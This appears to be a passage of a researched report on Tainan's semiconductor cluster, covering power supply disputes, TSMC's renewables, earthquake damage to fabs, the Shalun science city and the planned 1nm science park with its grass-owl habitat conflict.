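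Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*, reports that the ministry intends to add 26 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, which is the government's main plan for supplying more power. An energy executive quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan industries should follow electricity supply in AI era* (2026) suggested instead putting industries that use a lot of power where electricity and grid capacity already exist. Tainan's park, by contrast, has grown for years in a city that imports most of its power, and residents fought a developer's attempt to build a large plant nearby.

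### The Jiuwei gas plant

Jiuwei was a plan for two gas-fired units of 600 megawatts each. The developer, a subsidiary of Shinfox Energy, wanted to lease 25.9 hectares of farmland in Anding from the state-owned Taiwan Sugar Corporation. In January 2023 the developer signed a contract to sell the plant's output to Taipower from 2026. The ministry wanted a plant nearby because the park's expansion was raising electricity demand.

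The site was just north of the National Museum of Taiwan History, close to homes in neighbouring Annan district. In a January 2023 opinion piece in the Taipei Times, Ming Turner, an academic who lives in Annan, complained that the developer had not followed the correct procedures and pointed out that two power stations already affected Tainan's air. Tracy Cheng, a Greenpeace campaigner, wrote in the same newspaper that more than 10,000 residents had signed a petition against the plant by February. She also cited the risk of gas explosions and the presence of grass owls, a protected species.

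Turner estimated that the plant would emit 309 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year and warned that its chimney could be no taller than 53 metres because the site lay under a flight path, according to Taipei Times (2023). The annual total is low for a plant of that size, at about 0.05 grams per kilowatt-hour if the plant ran 60% of the time. The chimney's height is the stronger objection, because exhaust from a short chimney disperses less before it reaches the ground, and there were schools and a hospital nearby.

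Many residents were angered most that the electricity was for the science park. Cheng called TSMC the plant's biggest customer and wanted it to oppose the project publicly. The customer was actually Taipower, and the power would have gone into the public grid. But the ministry wanted the plant because of the park's growth, so the residents were right about its purpose.

Generating Tainan's electricity elsewhere also raises a question of fairness, because people there live with the smoke. CET Taiwan makes this complaint about the planned science park at Shalun, which would take its power directly from the Hsinta power plant and leave Kaohsiung with the pollution. The group accepts that regions should share electricity, but it wants large users to do more to reduce the burden.

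The developer offered to turn 15 hectares of the site into an ecological park, but the city council still resolved not to agree to the development. By March 2024 the developer had proposed another site, in the Shugu industrial park in Xinshi, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Tainan Jiuwei Nanke power station*. In September 2026, 墨新聞's *「反九崴急先鋒」邱昭勝* reported that the project had been withdrawn. The article credits 邱昭勝, a city councillor who had led protests, but it reads like a tribute to him, so it is weak evidence of why the developer gave up. The withdrawal means Tainan will not get 1.2 gigawatts that Taipower had expected to buy from 2026.

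### Solar farms and TSMC's renewable power

Tainan's sunny coast is well suited to solar power, but people already use much of the land. In Qigu district, a solar company applied in 2022 to build a 98.89-megawatt plant on state land. The city told the company that the area was environmentally sensitive and that people farmed oysters there, and asked it to hold a local briefing.

The company and the city went to court over the revocation of the project's permission. The city won in the Kaohsiung High Administrative Court in July 2024 (高雄高等行政法院, *112年度訴字第256號*). In January 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back (最高行政法院, *113年度上字第479號*), so after more than three years it was still unclear whether the plant could go ahead.

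In Qigu, the government lets developers put solar panels over part of a fish pond as long as the pond still produces at least 70% of a normal harvest. Many fish farmers rent their ponds, and a solar company can offer the landowner more than a tenant can. Tenants have complained that landlords end their leases to make way for panels. The harvest rule does not guarantee that the same farmer will keep working the pond.

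On ordinary farmland, developers could apply to the city to convert plots of less than two hectares, so they split larger fields into smaller pieces and applied for each separately. The agriculture minister moved to stop this in July 2020, after complaints that the practice was breaking up farmland. The Control Yuan, the government's watchdog, later investigated Tainan's approvals because auditors suspected that the city had not properly checked the green buffers around solar sites.

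The conflict is over fairly small amounts of electricity by a chipmaker's standards. Solar panels in Taiwan produce, on average, about a seventh of their rated output. Matching the Kaohsiung fab's annual consumption would take about 15 plants the size of the Qigu project, and they would produce nothing at night.

TSMC has looked mainly to offshore wind instead. In 2020 it agreed to buy all the output of a 920-megawatt Ørsted project off Changhua for 20 years. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* reports that renewables supplied 20.1% of the company's electricity in its latest annual results, apparently for 2025. The share was 9% in 2021, when, by Cheng's figures, Samsung's was 20% and Intel's was 80%.

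The company-wide figure overstates TSMC's use of renewable energy in Taiwan, because its overseas sites already run entirely on renewables. If those sites use about a tenth of its electricity, the share in Taiwan is about 11%. TSMC is aiming for 35% company-wide, apparently in 2026, then 60% by 2030 and 100% by 2040. The first target is plausible, because the Ørsted project alone could supply around 13% of the company's current needs once it is fully running.

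The 2030 target is much harder because consumption keeps growing. If TSMC's electricity use in Taiwan grows as fast as Taipower expects for the chip industry, 60% of its 2030 use will be about 25 billion kilowatt-hours, as much as the company's total use there in 2024. Offshore wind has also run into trouble. Offshore Wind (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government moved to end its contract for a 700-megawatt project.

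CET Taiwan argues that TSMC should organise and build new green power supply itself, rather than only buying what is on sale. A proposed law would push TSMC in that direction by making large users provide more of their own generation and storage. The criticism is fair because the market is small, so when TSMC buys from an existing wind farm, its share of green power rises but other companies have less to buy.

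### What shaking does to a fab

A chipmaker can lose tens of thousands of wafers in an earthquake that does no structural damage to its factory. Lithography machines align each new pattern with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometres, so they stop at the first strong tremor. Other machines stop mid-step, which puts the wafers inside at the same risk as a voltage dip does. Furnaces are especially vulnerable because they hold stacks of a hundred or more wafers in quartz racks. If the shaking breaks pieces off the wafers or the quartz, the debris contaminates the rest of the batch.

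Engineers then have to inspect, clean and recalibrate the machines before production can resume, and a strong aftershock can undo part of that work. Undamaged wafers can spoil while they wait, because some steps have to follow one another within hours.

### The earthquakes of 2016 and 2025

Two earthquakes have severely tested the Tainan fabs. The first struck Meinong, in Kaohsiung, at 3:57 a.m. on 6 February 2016. It killed 117 people, nearly all of them in one apartment building that collapsed in Tainan. In its first statement (2016), TSMC reported no structural damage and said the machines had not shifted. It expected to return more than 95% of them to normal in two to three days, and to lose no more than 1% of the quarter's shipments.

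That proved far too optimistic. On 17 February TSMC (2016) said that deliveries from Fab 14A, the older part of Fab 14, would be 10 to 50 days late, and that about 100,000 wafers would be delayed until the next quarter. Fab 6 would also be late with 20,000 smaller wafers. CIO's *Strong Taiwan quake appears to have little effect on chip industry* put the output of TSMC's large Tainan fab at more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the delay amounted to about a month's production.

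The second earthquake struck Chiayi in the early hours of 21 January 2025. Kuo and Li's *Southern Taiwan Earthquake Disrupts Semiconductor Production* reports that TSMC, UMC and Innolux all stopped production lines in Tainan, and that analysts expected them to lose at least half a day's output. Fabs began to restart that morning despite debris in the furnaces, according to I-Connect007's *Taiwan Earthquake Shows Minimal Impact on Wafer Fabs*.

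Estimates of the damage rose over the following days, as they had in 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* first gave a range of 10,000 to 20,000 wafers. By 24 January the research firm TrendForce was citing reports of 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers at Fab 18 and more than 30,000 at Fab 14. These numbers come from suppliers and the press. TSMC (2025) said only that it had scrapped "a certain number" of wafers. It put its loss at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, the same amount given in its annual report.

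| | 6 February 2016 | 21 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, as given by TSMC | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Shaking at the park | Strongest that Fabs 6 and 14 had experienced | Intensity above 4 on Taiwan's scale of 0 to 7 |
| Main TSMC fabs affected | 6 and 14A | 14 and 18 |
| Wafers | About 120,000 delivered late | Roughly 55,000 to 60,000 damaged (unofficial) |
| Recovery | Fab 14A deliveries 10 to 50 days late | Fab 18 fully running by 23 January, Fab 14 slower |
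| TSMC's stated loss | Included in its quarterly forecast | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance |

The loss in 2025, about US$160 million, was less than 1% of the revenue TSMC expected that quarter. It was still larger than the NT$3 billion TSMC lost in the much stronger earthquake of April 2024, which struck off Hualien, on the other side of the island. A moderate earthquake near Tainan can therefore be worse for the city than a major one farther away.

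### Whether the changes after 2016 helped

TSMC had been preparing for earthquakes long before 2016. After a devastating earthquake in central Taiwan in 1999, it began designing new buildings for forces 25% greater than the law required, according to TSMC's *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements*. It added dampers in 2008, and in 2012 it gave new fabs in Tainan a type of foundation that it says reduces shaking by 25%. It began mounting furnaces on isolation platforms in 2013 and set up an early warning system in 2015.

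After the Meinong earthquake, TSMC braced ceilings in its existing buildings and fitted stoppers to keep the tall wafer-storage units from sliding. Outside experts assessed the older buildings, and work to strengthen them began in 2017. TSMC also tested equipment on a shaking table with Taiwan's national earthquake engineering centre, and it trained 180 employees as earthquake guards.

The best evidence that such measures work comes from 2016, before these changes. The older Fab 14A had delays of up to 50 days, while those at the newer Fab 14B, in the same park, were negligible. Fudzilla reported that Fab 14B's machines were fully back to normal within a week. The two fabs made different products, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison strongly suggests that newer buildings and equipment shortened the delays.

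TSMC recovered faster from the 2025 earthquake than from the one in 2016. Fab 18, which it began building in 2018, was running fully within about two days, while about half the equipment at the older Fab 14 was reportedly affected. TSMC announced no delays like those of 2016. The faster recovery is consistent with the changes made after 2016 having helped, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the shaking may well have been weaker in 2025 even though the magnitude was the same.

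The evidence that they saved wafers is even weaker. The reported damage in 2025 included wafers from Fab 14B, which had little damage in 2016, and tens of thousands more from Fab 18, which was designed after the Meinong review. TSMC seems to have become good at protecting its buildings and machines, but it has not found a way to protect all the wafers. Those wafers are also becoming more valuable as Tainan moves from 5nm to 3nm, so losing the same number in a future earthquake will cost more.

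## Shalun Smart Green Energy Science City

Shalun is a research and demonstration district beside Tainan's high-speed rail station, about 20 kilometres south of the Tainan Science Park. The cabinet approved it on 27 October 2016 as a centre for green energy, and construction began on 30 March 2018. Its main research building now houses mostly cybersecurity companies, chip designers, start-ups and a self-driving vehicle laboratory. The government also plans a science park for chip factories at Shalun, about half the size of the Tainan Science Park.

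### From green energy to smart technology

Several public bodies share the district. Tainan City Government's *Shalun Smart Green Energy Science City* lists the science and economic affairs ministries among the city's partners. The economic affairs ministry coordinates the search for tenants and has its own green-energy demonstration site there. The science ministry, now the National Science and Technology Council, built the research centre. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has a campus in the district. There is also a convention centre and an outlet mall.

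The research centre was originally to have five buildings and cost NT$7.89 billion over ten years, according to a May 2022 report by the Control Yuan. In November 2019 the cabinet decided to open it to smart-technology companies and start-ups. The ministry then cut the plan to two buildings and NT$5.84 billion, and turned the land for the third phase into an outdoor test ground.

Both buildings ran late. The first opened in April 2021, more than six months behind schedule, and still had no companies in it eight days beforehand. The second, a start-up incubator, went through three failed tenders before the ministry found a contractor in December 2021, and its completion date slipped to November 2023. The ministry blamed rising prices and a shortage of workers, which it attributed partly to TSMC's construction in the Tainan park.

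The government spent NT$20.4 million preparing a start-up cluster at Shalun under the economic affairs ministry, then told the ministry to develop one in Kaohsiung instead. The Control Yuan agreed with auditors that some of the spending was uneconomic, but did not blame the science ministry, because the cabinet had changed the policy.

### What operates at Shalun

By the end of January 2022 the first building was 79% occupied, with 17 companies on three floors and 35 start-ups on another. The best-known tenant is MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, which opened a research centre there to recruit engineers in the south. Its staff work on parts of the main processor for mobile phones. The centre is the district's clearest link to the chip industry, although a design office doesn't need to be near a fab.

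Taiwan CAR Lab, on the ground floor, tests self-driving vehicles. Its closed course opened in February 2019 on 1.75 hectares near the station, with mock junctions, traffic signals and other road layouts. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation there, such as a scooter cutting in, without risk to the public, and use the results when they apply to test on ordinary roads. As evidence of progress, the Control Yuan cited an agreement to offer testing against international regulations and joint work with vehicle companies, neither of which measures how safely the vehicles drive.

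The building's cybersecurity laboratories have copies of the control systems that run factories, utilities and green-energy equipment, so researchers can test attacks and defences without stopping a real plant. Cybersecurity is a practical concern for Tainan because in August 2018 a computer virus halted machines at several TSMC sites, including one in the Tainan park. A training centre in the building works with National Cheng Kung University in Tainan and Feng Chia University in Taichung. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University teaches AI to graduate students at its own campus near the station.

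Energy storage has become a smaller part of the district than its name suggests. The ministry installed a vanadium flow battery in the first building and ordered another for the second. These batteries store energy in tanks of liquid, and larger tanks store more, so the design suits a building or small grid that needs power for hours. The ministry had also chosen six green-energy research teams for the first building, but after the change of plan it referred them to the economic affairs ministry's site. Two companies had been approved for that site by early 2022.

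### AI projects elsewhere in Tainan

The city's most direct use of AI for the chip industry is at the Yongkang reclaimed water plant. Taiwan AI Cloud, part of the Asus group, built a monitoring system there with National Cheng Kung University and other partners. Cameras identify large pieces of rubbish, and other sensors measure grease and water levels. The system sends the data over a private 5G network, and a generative AI model trained on experts' past decisions suggests what operators should do when something goes wrong.

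UNIKO's Hardware reports that the system can predict changes in water quality 30 minutes ahead. The advance warning probably comes from measuring the sewage before it reaches the plant, which would give operators time to adjust the treatment or divert a bad batch. But the report reads like a company announcement and gives no rate of false alarms or missed incidents, so the 30 minutes is better treated as a design goal than a test result. The system also stores its readings on a blockchain to prevent later tampering, though this can't correct wrong readings from a faulty sensor.

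The national AI computing centre, in the Tainan Science Park, is much larger. The National Center for High-performance Computing opened it in December 2025 with a power capacity of 15 megawatts. Its main supercomputer, Nano 4, has 1,760 Nvidia H200 accelerators and 144 newer Blackwell ones. The H200 is made with a 5nm-family process, so many of these chips may well have started as wafers at nearby Fab 18. Universities, government agencies and companies can apply for time on the centre's machines.

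### The southern corridor

In January 2025 the cabinet approved a plan to connect sites like these with the chip industry in a corridor from Chiayi through Tainan and Kaohsiung to Pingtung. The cabinet calls the plan a "new Silicon Valley" for the south. One aim is to narrow the gap with northern Taiwan, which has long had most of the high-tech jobs.

The manufacturing half of the corridor already exists. Besides its fabs in Tainan and Kaohsiung, TSMC has begun volume production at its first packaging plants in Chiayi, according to 中央社's *嘉科二期台積電再設3座廠 打造全球先進封裝重鎮* (2026). Being close together lets these factories share suppliers and engineers, and move a wafer from fab to packaging plant in under an hour.

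The AI half is weaker. A software company gains little from having a fab nearby, because it rents computing time or buys finished servers. It may even have to compete with TSMC for engineers. The computing centre and the test facilities give AI companies a better reason to come, but they are much smaller than the factories. The computing centre has a capacity of 15 megawatts, about a fourteenth of the peak demand given in the 2024 review for TSMC's newest Kaohsiung fab.

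Lin Chien-cheng, a retired engineering professor who supports the new science park, thinks factories would solve this problem. 黃文博 reported in September 2026 that Lin points to Tsukuba, a Japanese science city whose growth suffered because it had research institutes but too little industry. Shalun's record only partly supports the comparison. Its first research building was slow to find tenants, but it was nearly four-fifths full within a year of opening, even though there was no fab next door.

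### The planned science park for 1nm fabs

On 2 November 2026 Wu Cheng-wen, the science minister, told a chip conference that the government planned a very large science park in Tainan and expected to break ground in 2027. The park would mainly provide land for 1nm fabs, according to IT之家's *中国台湾地区拟在台南建设大型科学园区，因应 1nm 晶圆厂建设需求* (2026).

The site in that report is almost certainly Shalun, though the report does not name it. Six weeks earlier, 吳's *南科沙崙園區需經二階環評* (2026) described the proposed Shalun park as land for TSMC's 1nm and other next-generation fabs. The park bureau wants to build what it calls the Shalun Ecological Science Park on a Taiwan Sugar Corporation farm. Local groups often call it the fourth phase of the STSP.

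| | Planned Shalun park |
|---|---|
| Total area | 531 hectares |
| Land for industry | About 250 hectares |
| Public cost | NT$122.7 billion |
| Expected annual output | NT$2.24 trillion |
| Expected jobs | 35,000 |
| Long-term power demand | 2.7 gigawatts |
| Annual electricity use | 23.7 billion kilowatt-hours |

The figures for cost, output and jobs date from September 2025, when the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning body, approved the project. The park bureau's operating fund covers the cost. Fabs would cost far more. TSMC has invested about 15 times as much in Fab 18 alone. The output forecast already looks modest, since the existing Tainan campus earned more in the first eight months of 2026.

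#### Power and water

The annual electricity figure assumes the park would draw 2.7 gigawatts continuously all year, which is realistic for fabs. That would be nearly as much electricity as TSMC used in all of Taiwan in 2024. A supply of 2.7 gigawatts would be enough for about 13 fabs like the one in Kaohsiung, at 210 megawatts each. The 250 hectares of land would hold a similar number, 14 or 15 sites of 17 hectares each.

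Cheng Hsiu-jung, who heads the park bureau, said Taipower has agreed to the park's electricity plan. Environmental groups fear that supplying the park as well as TSMC's 2nm fabs from the Hsinta plant would keep five gas units there, already almost 30 years old, running past their planned retirement. They also want large users to pay for new grid equipment, as Google and other technology companies have promised to do in the United States.

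The bureau's renewable energy target is also disputed. The park would have to get 45% of its power from renewables by 2040 and 100% by 2050, ten years after TSMC's own target date. Cheng said it was good that TSMC was more ambitious. But the groups have good reason to want TSMC's date written into the environmental review, because a developer has to keep the commitments it makes there, while TSMC can revise its own target.

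The park's power demand gives a rough estimate of its water needs. TSMC uses about 100 million tonnes of water a year, or around 4 tonnes for every megawatt-hour of electricity it uses in Taiwan. At that ratio, the new park would need about 250,000 tonnes a day, compared with roughly 150,000 for the whole Tainan campus now. The actual figure could be much lower, because newer fabs use more electricity for each wafer and recycle more of their water. Even half that estimate would exceed the capacity of the first phase of the desalination plant planned at Jiangjun.

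#### The grass owls

The farm is also an important habitat for the eastern grass owl, which nests on the ground in tall grass and hunts mice there at night. Taiwan may have fewer than 300 left. In May 2025, the park bureau responded to objections from conservation groups by saying it had consulted 11 organisations, whose suggestions included surveying a wider area, keeping some habitat inside the park and creating more outside it. That September, the science council promised to preserve 175 hectares of green space, according to 環境資訊中心's *Trouble in the Nest*.

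In October, *批南科4期開發案霸凌草鴞 環團籲劃設保育區* (吳, 2026) reported conservation groups' calculation that the plan would still destroy most of the owls' grassland habitat, removing 263 hectares and leaving 138 inside and outside the park. Huang Huan-chang, who leads a local research association, called this "bullying" the owls and complained that the remaining land was broken into pieces. Lee Hsin-chang, the bureau's deputy head, said the bureau would adjust the plan but also had to protect other species. Turning woodland into grassland for the owls would harm those that live in trees.

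The groups have won one small concession so far. At a September meeting, members of the environmental review committee supported sparing about 11 hectares where owls are especially active. The bureau had planned a car park and a waste centre there, and said in October that it would consider alternatives for both. Lin, the retired professor, has proposed a continuous reserve of more than 150 hectares to the south. This would address the complaint about broken-up land, but about 110 hectares of it is planted forest, part of which would need to be cleared for the owls.

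#### Timetable and TSMC's position

The project's environmental review is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the review committee sent the project to the second stage, a more demanding process for projects that may do serious harm. The September meeting was about which questions the review must cover, and the full assessment will follow.

Taipei Times reported that the government's 2025 timetable had the environmental and land-use reviews finishing by the end of 2027, with land acquisition and construction starting only after that. Wu's plan to break ground in 2027 therefore leaves almost no room for delay. If work on a fab began at the end of that year, mass production would start between late 2030 and late 2032, based on Wei's rule of thumb that it takes three to five years from construction.

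That might suit TSMC, which has other process generations to introduce first. *台積電在中科二擴1.4奈米新廠進度超前 中科認四廠完工年營業額5千億是低估* (蘇, 2026) reports that TSMC is building four fabs for its 1.4nm process in Taichung and should complete the first in April 2027. Volume production with that process should start in 2028, according to IT之家.

Wu's statement shows that the government wants 1nm fabs in Tainan, but it does not commit TSMC to building them. The strongest public sign of the company's interest came at the shareholder meeting in June 2026, when Wei said he hoped the number of owls would grow to 400. He would have little reason to discuss the owls if TSMC had no interest in the site.

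Earlier reports about 1nm fabs are a reason for caution. In January 2024, TSMC was still considering sites after a report that the first 1nm fab would go to Chiayi, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC still eyeing 1nm fab venues following report* (2024). TSMC has since used its land in the Chiayi park for packaging plants. Shalun is a stronger candidate than Chiayi was because the government is designing a whole park around the fabs, but TSMC can still choose another site while the review continues.
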